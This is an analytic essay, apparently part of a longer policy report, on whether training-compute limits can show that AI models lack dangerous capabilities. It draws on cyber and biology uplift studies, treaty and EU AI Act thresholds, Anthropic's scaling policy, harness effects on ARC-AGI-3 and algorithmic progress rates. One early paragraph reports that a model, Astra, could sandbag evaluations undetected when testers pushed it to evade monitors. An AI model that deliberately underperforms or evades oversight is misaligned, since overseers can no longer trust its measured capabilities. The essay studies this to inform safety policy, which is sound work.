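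Clymer and colleagues propose that developers forecast what a model might learn to do by extrapolating the relation between training compute and capability. They treat compute as support for direct tests of the model. Someone who rules out general intelligence before training starts has no model to test, so they can test only existing models below the compute limit and have to leave a margin wide enough for every model that somebody might later train with the same compute.

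How sure the speaker has to be depends on the harm. Clymer and colleagues use 0.1% as an illustrative limit on the chance of a catastrophe while a system is in use. If there are ten separate routes to catastrophe, each can contribute only 0.01% on average. Koessler and colleagues note that American aviation rules are far stricter, allowing a failure that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight hours. A speaker who is 95% sure that a model lacks an ability accepts a less than 5% chance of catastrophe from it, because somebody also has to use the ability and succeed, but the remaining doubt is still large by these standards.

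Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous capabilities as practical and potentially strong evidence, but expect them to stop working for very capable systems. They think an AI that could automate half of all cognitive work, measured by economic value, would probably have a dangerous ability. This limitation matters less for an exclusion, which concerns smaller models. Even so, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which sketches an inability argument with several capability "red lines", does not claim that such a case would be sound even for near-term systems.

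A low score is also evidence of inability only if the model tried to do well. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered it very unlikely that the models of the time could deliberately hide their capabilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can underperform in evaluations undetected when testers push it to evade the company's monitors. OpenAI's findings so far come largely from tests in which testers instructed the model to do this.

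### Does compute bound these abilities?

A harmful ability can be narrow, and narrow abilities can need much less compute than general ones. Heim and Koessler estimate a hundredfold difference for biology tools, so a speaker who chose a limit of 10^24 FLOP by studying language models might need one nearer 10^22 for those tools. An exclusion that covers "any model" has to cover them too, even though most are harmless.

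In July 2026, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best public comparison of downloadable models with the leading commercial ones at cyberattack. The institute tested two downloadable models from that year, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The first test had 70 short tasks, from some that a data analyst could do to others that usually require ten years' experience in security. On these, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier.

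In a second test, each model attacked a simulated company network with about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model released seven months before it. AISI concludes that downloadable models are four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber capability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. It does not predict how soon downloadable models will match the large improvements it saw in two commercial models in April 2026.

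We can't infer from these gaps how much compute cyber capability requires, because AISI compares release dates, not training runs. It also compares running costs. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. But a low price may come from an efficient model or a small profit margin, so it is weak evidence of how much compute was used in training. The release dates do suggest how long a developer's safeguards can limit access to a capability, because after a few months people can download a model of similar strength and remove its safeguards. An exclusion based on compute wouldn't depend on safeguards, but the evidence on cyberattacks doesn't support one so far.

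Some danger thresholds depend on the user as well as the model. Whether a model reaches the High level in biology depends on how much a novice can do with it, and a novice may be unable to follow advice that an expert could use immediately. The compute needed to reach such a threshold could therefore vary with the kind of user.

AI research has the same complication. OpenAI's Critical level includes producing new generations of models in a fifth of the usual time. Whether a model makes that possible depends partly on how many copies the company can run and how much computing power it has for experiments. The same model might therefore reach the threshold at one company but not at another with fewer chips. METR thinks systems will automate much of AI research once their time horizons reach tens of hours, a threshold that depends less on the company.

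### A trial with 153 novices

The biology threshold is unusual because researchers have run a large experiment that comes close to testing it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together model the process of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet with language models blocked. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

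The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The trial does not rule out that the models helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with the models and 19% without. Because there were so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds about a quarter of the time.

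Other results favoured the group with language models. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the group with language models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. After seeing the results, they pooled the data from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be a moderate hindrance, no effect, or more than a doubling.

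Excluding a harmful amount of help requires naming the smallest amount that would matter, then showing that the whole interval lies below it. For a typical task, these results exclude a tripling but not a doubling, and OpenAI's threshold of "meaningful" help doesn't specify which figure to use. The results also don't cover a complete project, because the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and it simplified some of the work.

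Hong and colleagues' findings do provide some support for an exclusion at 10^24 FLOP. Participants could use OpenAI's GPT-4 series models, and Epoch AI estimates that training the original GPT-4 took about 20 times that much compute. If much larger models helped only modestly, a smaller one from the same period would probably have helped less.

But that inference covers only the methods of mid-2025 and users with four hours of training in using the models. About 40% of the participants with language models never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial is also weak evidence about OpenAI's Critical level, which concerns experts, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer models built for biology make fewer errors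 in designing experiments and analysing genetic sequences.

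## A threshold set by comparison with an existing model

A speaker can avoid defining a capability by choosing a model R that people already use and tolerate, then claiming that no system trained with at most L FLOP will be more capable than R. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) described its lowest danger level partly in this way. That level covers systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a language model from 2018 or a program trained only to play chess. Readers can understand these examples without a theory of intelligence, and researchers can test R as often as they like.

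The argument has two premises:

1. No run at or below L will produce a system more capable than R.
2. R is safe enough.

The compute used to train R doesn't establish the first premise, because a better method might produce a more capable model with the same compute, as when DeepMind's Chinchilla outperformed the older Gopher. L therefore must be well below the compute used for R.

For a safety argument, the comparison must also hold in each harmful domain separately. If a_j(X) is the ability of system X in harmful domain j, then a_j(new model) ≤ a_j(R) must hold for every j. A small biology tool could exceed R in biology even if it can't write text, so anyone making the claim has to exempt specialised systems or compare them with a different reference.

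Any doubt about what R can do is also a doubt about the second premise. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do, so R may have abilities that no one has found. If Anthropic discovered that a model already in use could pass a danger test after all, its procedure was to stop supplying the model to new customers and check how existing ones were using it.

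People also tolerate R under particular conditions. A company may run R on its own servers, filter requests and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. An equally capable new model that anyone can download is less safe without these safeguards. And if R turns out to be dangerous, a new model may still be no more capable than R, but that will no longer be reassuring.

### A treaty limit just below the models of 2025

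The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose relies on such a comparison. They would have preferred to limit capabilities directly, but they think nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training. They therefore looked at how existing models perform and chose amounts of compute that appear safe with the algorithms of mid-2025.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Limit or comparison model |
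|---|---|
| 10^22 | Runs above this need approval and monitoring |
| 10^23 | Ban on further training of existing models above this |
| 10^24 | Ban on new training runs above this |
| 3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| 4 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| 5 × 10^24 | gpt-oss-120B |

The main limit is slightly below the compute of models that were near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues don't expect models at the limit to be dangerous with current algorithms, and they want that margin in case algorithms improve. They chose 10^22 on similar grounds, because models of that size have so far seemed harmless.

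A relative threshold can be useful even though nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous, because it requires evidence that the reference models are safe enough rather than an estimate of that scale. Some evidence of their safety exists, such as the trial with 153 novices, though that trial was inconclusive.

Scher and colleagues also give a practical reason for stopping before any system can automate AI research. Once such a system exists, limiting training is no longer enough, because running the system could produce more efficient algorithms. Governments would then also have to control how people use models, which would require more intrusive inspections.

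The treaty would allow models stronger than the three comparison models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many are available to download, so no government can recall them. The treaty leaves these models in use and limits further training of each to 10^23 FLOP, which is only 0.5% of the roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train GPT-4. But improvements after pre-training can add far more capability than the compute they use would suggest, so even this small allowance could make a model much more capable. The most capable systems in circulation would probably be improved versions of these older models, not new ones trained at the limit.

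The comparison also goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite a rate of progress that cuts the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a run at the limit would match DeepSeek-V3 after one year and gpt-oss-120B after about a year and a half. The treaty would restrict research to prevent this. Runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors could pause a run that showed worrying abilities. The treaty's technical body could also lower the limits. These measures would keep the first premise true by controlling which methods people use, so it would fail for anyone who evaded the controls.

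Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons as a precedent for a numerical limit. That treaty limited explosive power itself, whereas a cap on FLOP limits only one ingredient of a model's ability. Their draft addresses this difference by assuming in law that any unauthorised run above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors would then have to prove only how much compute someone used.

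### Two thresholds in European law

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition resembles the weak reading of general intelligence. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that listing the tasks isn't feasible, so they use a simpler test. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text.

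The 10^23 FLOP threshold comes from a passage in the Act's preamble about models with at least a billion parameters that learn from a large amount of data. By the formula C = 6ND, a model with exactly a billion parameters would need almost 17 trillion tokens to reach it. The Commission's draft had proposed 10^22 FLOP (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). The Commission raised the figure because the smaller models among its examples were research projects by universities and non-profit groups, which it considered unrepresentative of the models the law should cover. The tenfold increase was therefore a decision about whom to regulate and doesn't show how much compute generality requires.

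The test also allows exceptions in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if training it took 10^24 FLOP, and a model trained with less than 10^23 FLOP is general-purpose if it displays significant generality. The smallest version of Llama 2, an Emerging AGI by Morris and colleagues' grading, was trained with just under 10^23 FLOP. The European figure is therefore not evidence that smaller training runs can't produce general ability.

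The second threshold is explicitly relative. Under the Act, a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if it has "capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. It does not presume that models trained with less compute lack them, and the Commission can designate one of these models as posing a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

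A company whose model crosses the threshold can try to rebut the presumption by arguing that this model, exceptionally, does not pose a systemic risk. It can make this argument when it notifies the European Commission, which it must do within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will, possibly before training starts. Under the guidelines, the company should provide benchmark results, which may be forecasts "based on scaling analyses". The Commission also strongly advises companies to describe anything else that affects the model's abilities, including its architecture and size, its training data and methods, the tools it will use and the length of text it can handle. The company bears the burden of proof and can't rely on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a model with safeguards still poses the risk. The company's extra duties apply while the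 Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the argument, the company must notify it again when the facts change substantially.

This kind of forecast is a compute-based exclusion with a practical use. It is much easier to defend than a claim about every run below some limit, because it concerns one run whose method, data and size the company already knows. The company can extrapolate from its own smaller runs, as Krajewski and colleagues did, and the Commission can check the forecast once the model exists.

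But a successful rebuttal may show only that other models are better. The Commission states that "most advanced" does not refer to a fixed level of capability and expects the level to change over time. GPT-4 would have met the threshold when OpenAI released it in March 2023, because it was then among the most advanced models. A company that trained an identical model today could do everything with it that GPT-4 could do in 2023, yet would have a good case for exemption because GPT-5 is at least 24 points ahead on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

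### Fresh tests after a fourfold rise

Developers have used relative thresholds to decide when a new model needs testing. Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic tested for dangerous capabilities whenever a model's effective compute had risen fourfold, even during training. It also planned tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools.

The company chose the factor of four to fit inside a safety buffer. It aimed to design tests that would give a warning a sixfold rise in effective compute before a model became dangerous. Suppose the warning comes at W, so that danger begins at 6W. In the worst case, one test finds the model just below W and gives no warning. The next test comes just below 4W and gives the warning, leaving a factor of 1.5 before danger begins. The scheme works if ability grows smoothly with effective compute, but a dangerous skill that appeared suddenly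 at 2W would be present before the second test.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) changed the rule to a comparison with the last model to undergo a full assessment. Anthropic would check whether a new model was "notably more capable" than that one. This meant that the new model had at least four times the effective compute, as measured by automated tests in risky domains, or that six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. If a model met neither condition, "no further testing is necessary", although a designated officer could still order a full assessment.

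Anthropic thus assumed that a model not much more capable than one it had already cleared was safe enough to skip the full assessment. A fourfold increase in effective compute adds between 5 and 6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, based on estimates by Ho and colleagues, and makes the time horizon 1.9 times as long, based on estimates by Whitfill and colleagues. These gains are moderate, but they could matter for a model that had only just passed its last assessment, so Anthropic let the officer set a limit lower than fourfold on further training in such cases.

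Effective compute in this rule is mostly a measure of performance, since Anthropic inferred it from test results instead of counting operations. The company called the best way to measure it an open research question. Anthropic used calendar time to account for improvements made after pre-training because it had no measure of their effect.

Under the rule, the company compares a new model with the last one it fully assessed, not the last one it released. Suppose each release has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before. The fourth release after an assessment will have about 5 times the effective compute of the assessed model, so it needs a new assessment. If the company compared each release only with its predecessor, the fourfold condition would never apply, and the tenth release would have about 58 times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model.

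The full assessment used fixed definitions of danger, such as the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use biological or chemical weapons. The comparison determined only when to carry out that assessment, so an error in the comparison could delay the discovery of a danger but not change what counted as dangerous. Anthropic has since revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, and later versions may use a different trigger. One of them provides for Risk Reports, which the company publishes with some redactions and aims to have independent experts review.

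### References that move with the frontier

A fixed reference, such as gpt-oss-120B or a language model from 2018, stays the same as other models improve, while a moving reference, such as "the most advanced models", rises with them. Regulators have a good administrative reason to prefer a moving reference. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed different compute thresholds. They projected the world's total AI compute, estimated the share that developers would spend on training models for release, and divided that share between large and small runs in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

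In April 2025 there were about 30 publicly available models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning expect about 165 by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval from 103 to 306. For 10^26 FLOP, they expect the number to rise from 2 to about 81. They compare these fixed thresholds with "frontier-connected" ones, which depend on the largest training run so far. A threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run would include a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator could plan its staffing around that number. The forecasts may be too low, because the underlying database lists only notable models and so misses many smaller ones.

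The number of models stays steady because the threshold keeps rising. The largest run of 2023 in Kumar and Manning's data was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so that year's threshold would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If the largest run grew fourfold a year, the threshold would reach about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 2028. A model trained with 200 times GPT-4's compute would then fall below the threshold and be exempt from the extra rules. This comparison doesn't count any improvement in methods.

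Capability can drift in the same way. Suppose a regulator calls a model unremarkable if its time horizon is at most half that of the best model METR has measured. The table applies this rule to METR's estimates.

| Date | Best model measured | Its 50% horizon | Unremarkable up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | Under 2 minutes |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 1.8 hours |
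| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | About 6 hours |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | At least 8 hours |

GPT-5 was the best model in August 2025 and unremarkable six months later, though it had not changed. By May 2026 the rule would have accepted a model that completes half of all day-long software tasks. The later estimates are very uncertain, but the problem would remain even if they were exact. If the best model became dangerous and then improved further, a second model could reach the level at which the first became dangerous and still count as unremarkable.

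A defender of moving references can reply that a lagging model adds little risk, because anyone who wants to do harm can use a better one. This is sometimes true, but the better model may run on its developer's servers behind safeguards, while the lagging one is free to download. By the same reasoning, each company could also justify its own dangerous model by pointing to another company's. Anthropic rejected this reasoning in 2023 because it feared a "race to the bottom", and measured risk against a world with search engines and textbooks but no other advanced AI systems. Its policy allowed a model's danger level to be lowered if defences against an attack improved, but not because a competitor had released an equally dangerous model.

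## What the threshold must assume about tools, further training and later algorithms

A claim that a new model will be no more capable than an old one doesn't specify what counts as the model, and neither does a claim about a benchmark score, a time horizon or a dangerous skill. "The model" could mean the trained network with the simplest software that makes it usable, the same network with good tools and days of computing time, or anything that somebody can later build from its weights. Each of these can do at least as much as the one before, so the same capability threshold may need a lower compute limit at each step.

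### A 90% threshold on ARC-AGI-3

Suppose someone had predicted, before OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, that the run would not produce a model able to score 90% on ARC-AGI-3. The benchmark consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a model must work out the rules and the goal by playing. A program called a harness shows the model each screen and passes its move back to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses, at six settings for how much Astra reasons before it acts. The costs are for a whole run of the test, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

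| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

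The prediction holds at every setting of the standard harness but fails at every setting of the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra, running in the adapter with no reasoning effort, beat its best result in the standard harness by 34 percentage points.

The main difference is memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had examined the standard harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on it. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part of it. OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep the reasoning and one to summarise a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public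 games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text. Neither change involved further training.

Capping the amount spent on running the model would not have removed the need to specify the software here, because the better results were also cheaper. A cap of $20,000 would have ruled out every run on the standard harness and allowed four of the six runs on the adapter, including the one that scored 99.9%.

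ARC Prize defends both harnesses because they measure different things. The standard one compares models under the same minimal conditions, and the organisation believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The adapter measures how well a model does with the features its own developer designed. An exclusion must assume the most favourable conditions a user could arrange, since anyone who wants the capability will choose them. The adapter may not provide those conditions. ARC Prize also gave Astra a sandbox for running code, and for one maze game the model wrote its own route-finder and a program to predict the guards' patrols. The organisation regards such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and that combined performance also determines the harm to the victim of an attack.

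The allowance for software still needs a limit. Someone who knew a benchmark's games could write a harness containing the solutions, and even a very weak model would then pass. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5 with the company's own harness, compared with an official 30.16%. The company is advertising its product, and only an independent test could show how much of the gain would carry over to other games. An exclusion could allow for any general-purpose software but not for software written for one test. That rule suits a benchmark, but an attacker can write software for a particular target, so an exclusion of a dangerous capability has to allow for whatever software the assumed attacker could write.

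### What the help is worth in training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such help, the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with C FLOP performs as well with an enhancement as a model trained with C′ FLOP does without it, the gain is

g = C′ / C

One of their examples compares two sizes of GPT-3 on mathematical word problems. The smaller model, with 6 billion parameters, wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and a second model, trained to recognise correct solutions, picked the best. This combination beat the 175-billion-parameter model working without a checker. The larger model took about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute at least 26-fold. Training the checker took about 0.05% of the original training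 compute, but each answer then took roughly 200 times as much computation.

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some above 20, but the gain depends heavily on the task. Training GPT-3 to follow instructions produced a gain of over 3,900 when people judged how well it followed them, but none on many other language tests. When Google's PaLM, after extra training on carefully cleaned scientific papers, answered each question many times and submitted the most common answer, the gain was over 2,000 on two hard sets of mathematics and science problems but only about 6 to 12 on two easier ones. A speaker therefore can't apply a factor from one benchmark to a different capability.

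In 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the method to models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. It fitted a curve of score against training compute for OpenAI's earlier models, then used the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match its reasoning successor, o1. The estimate was about nine times as much on graduate-level science questions. Across several models and three benchmarks, the central estimate was about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100, although the reasoning models probably took less than 20% more compute to train.

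A comparison of two Claude models suggested that the extra training and the longer thinking contributed about equally, which would make each worth a factor of about three. The effect of the training is in the weights, so everyone with a copy has it, whereas the effect of longer thinking depends on how much a user spends. Epoch AI warns that these figures rest on little data and on guesses about which model was developed from which. About a tenth of the benchmarks it checked showed essentially no improvement.

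### Taking the margin off the limit

Suppose tests show that models trained with M FLOP stay below the threshold when they have only simple software. If help is worth at most a factor of g, a model trained with M/g FLOP and given that help should be no better than one trained with M FLOP and left alone. The compute limit should then be

L = M / g

Taking base-10 logarithms gives log L = log M − log g. If M is 10^25, L is 10^24 when g is 10 and 10^23 when g is 100.

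A safety margin needs an upper bound on g, but many of the published values from Davidson and colleagues are lower bounds, because the data showed only that a small model with help had beaten a larger one without it. Selective reporting, however, biases published values upward, since researchers tend to present a new technique on the tests where it does best. Davidson and colleagues also suspect that several techniques together bring less than the product of their separate gains. Multiplying the gains would therefore probably give too large a margin, which is safer than one that is too small.

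The gain can also change with scale. Asking a model to reason step by step, for example, typically helps large models more than small ones. For an exclusion, the ratio must hold at the threshold itself, where there may be no data. Some tasks are also impossible without a tool. No amount of training lets a language model run a program if nothing executes its code. For such tasks g has no finite value, so the speaker has to test models that have the tool. The 37-point difference between Astra's two harnesses can't yet give a value for g either, because OpenAI has not published the model's training compute.

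These corrections concern known techniques. Because somebody may improve a model later, Davidson and colleagues advise developers to treat any measurement of a dangerous capability as a lower bound and to add a further safety buffer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an informal estimate by Anthropic that techniques applied after pre-training improve efficiency threefold each year. If that is right and the gains carry over to older models, even a model whose weights never change would need a margin that grows with time.

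### How quickly better methods use up a margin

According to Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026), better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The estimates in that range measure different things.

The lowest estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covers pre-training from 2012 to 2023 and so misses later gains from reinforcement learning. The sixfold estimate by Ho and colleagues uses their index of benchmark scores. They left out distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model, because the compute for the final run understates the total compute needed to produce them.

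The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which includes distilled models and improvements after pre-training. Using models from 2023 to 2025, it estimates how fast the smallest training run needed to reach each of a series of scores on Artificial Analysis' index shrank. The median rate was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold.

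The individual results behind those two figures ranged from twofold a year at one score to 30,000-fold at another. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* took this range as a sign that the method was unreliable. The author replied that removing two suspect models left the median at 16 and lowered the average only to 44, and that he expected a rate of 20-fold a year overall, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The commenter also objected that newer models are more likely to reason at length, which moves some of the compute from training to use. A speaker who has already subtracted a margin for reasoning would therefore count part of that improvement twice by also using the 60-fold rate.

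Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* found published estimates of progress in pre-training that range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author guesses that progress across all kinds of training is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He considers the evidence poor, partly because companies rarely publish their training compute. Statistical models also tend to assume that every company has equally good methods at a given date, and Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make one well-known estimate up to nine times too fast.

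If the compute limit is m times below the necessary compute today, and methods improve r-fold each year, the margin lasts

t = ln m / ln r

years. The table gives the result for each central estimate.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | A tenfold margin lasts | A hundredfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
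| Epoch AI, author's guess | 10 | 1 year | 2 years |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 10 months | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | Under 7 months | 1.1 years |

An exclusion should therefore have an expiry date. The right rate to assume depends partly on whether anyone has already reached the threshold. MIRI's figures describe catching up, which is easier than getting there first because developers know that the capability is possible and can train small models on the outputs of large ones. Until a model reaches the threshold, developers have none to copy, so the slower rates may be more suitable. Once a large run succeeds, the faster rates apply to everyone else.

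An exclusion may not hold for long. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, was trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP and scored 65.9 on the index. In the discussion of MIRI's post, the commenter who had doubted the method nevertheless predicted that within a year some model would reach 65 with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. If the interval leaves equal chances on either side, he was about 90% sure that an exclusion of that score at 10^24 FLOP would fail within a year.

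A smooth yearly rate may also hide sudden steps. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that leading companies regularly find improvements of a factor of 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. A single tenfold improvement could use up a tenfold margin as soon as other developers learned of it.

Peter Barnett worries that this would end with a dangerous model that somebody can train on a single consumer graphics card. The card that Byrnes considered, an RTX 4090, could perform about 2.6 × 10^21 operations in a year at its rated speed. If a dangerous model took 10^25 FLOP to train today, a year on that card would be enough in about seven and a half years if training efficiency tripled annually, and in two years if it rose sixtyfold annually. Both figures assume that methods improve as quickly for small training runs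 as for large ones.

### Whether small runs gain as much

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that some algorithmic improvements save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. They trained small versions of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, and of the LSTM, the design it replaced. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss, which takes a larger run. Most other changes they tested, such as better ways of normalising the numbers inside the network, helped by less than a factor of two and about equally at all the sizes they tried.

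Gundlach and colleagues put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at about 3,360-fold for a run of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. They extrapolated from these experiments and from published scaling laws, and added a published twofold gain for one technique they did not test. For very small runs, the gain was under 100-fold, even when they included rough estimates for better tokenisers and data. At the larger scale, two changes accounted for 88% of the gain, measured in powers of ten: the move to Transformers and the better balance between model size and amount of training text that Hoffmann and colleagues discovered.

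This suggests that the yearly rates above may overstate how fast an exclusion weakens when its compute limit stays fixed. Part of the measured progress came from running the same methods at larger scale, which can look like a series of new ideas when the baseline is an older method. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' examples, a series of growing modern models gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs but nothing relative to ordinary Transformers. Someone who makes an exclusion today should measure later progress against today's best method, at the compute limit.

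*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. In that case, an exclusion based on a fixed compute limit would stop weakening once better algorithms needed more compute than the limit allowed. A cap on compute might also slow the search for new methods, because some look unimpressive until someone tries them at scale.

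There are good reasons not to rely on this. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI notes that they extrapolated over about five powers of ten. *Algorithmic progress in language models* left such effects of scale out of its main model because they appeared small in its data. A limit of 10^24 FLOP is also over 75 times the compute of the run for which Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 3,360-fold gain, so it is well outside the range where progress was slow.

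Their experiments also left out better training data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the recent gains. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about the same training compute as GPT-3 but scores far higher on the MMLU exam, which implies progress of two- to fivefold a year at a fixed scale of roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

### One run or every run

A company that tells the European Commission its next model will fall short of the most advanced ones is making a claim about a single training run, so pre-training methods invented later don't affect it. The company must still answer the objections about software, tools and long computation when the model is used. If outsiders can get the weights, it must also allow for further training, with techniques that will keep improving for as long as copies exist. If the weights stay on its own servers, it can monitor how customers use the model and block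 risky changes, which Davidson and colleagues think could justify a smaller buffer.

A claim about every future run at or below the limit has to meet all the same objections, plus those about new methods, better data and distillation from models that don't exist yet. It can't treat the performance of past runs as a ceiling, as the rising boundary on hard mathematics problems showed. In symbols, the compute limit for a claim that has to last t years is

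L = M / (g × r^t)

Suppose that current models trained with 10^26 FLOP stay below the threshold when run with simple software, and that better tools and further training are worth a factor of 10 in compute. A claim about one run with current methods could then use a limit of 10^25 FLOP, provided no better techniques for improving the finished model appear. A claim about all runs over the next two years would need a lower limit, which depends on how fast algorithms improve. It would be about 10^24 FLOP if their efficiency grows threefold a year, 10^23 if it grows tenfold and 3 × 10^21 if it grows sixtyfold. The last figure partly double-counts the gains from tools and further training.

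The alternative is to slow the improvement itself. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose does this by restricting research and limiting further training of existing models. Peter Barnett, who builds on that proposal, thinks any restraint meant to last more than a few months would probably need some restrictions on research. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, so once a limit has become too high, the only way to correct it is to lower it. He also counts a system as dangerous if someone could modify it into one that causes catastrophic harm or helps build such a system. Under that definition, an exclusion has to cover everything that anyone could make from the weights.
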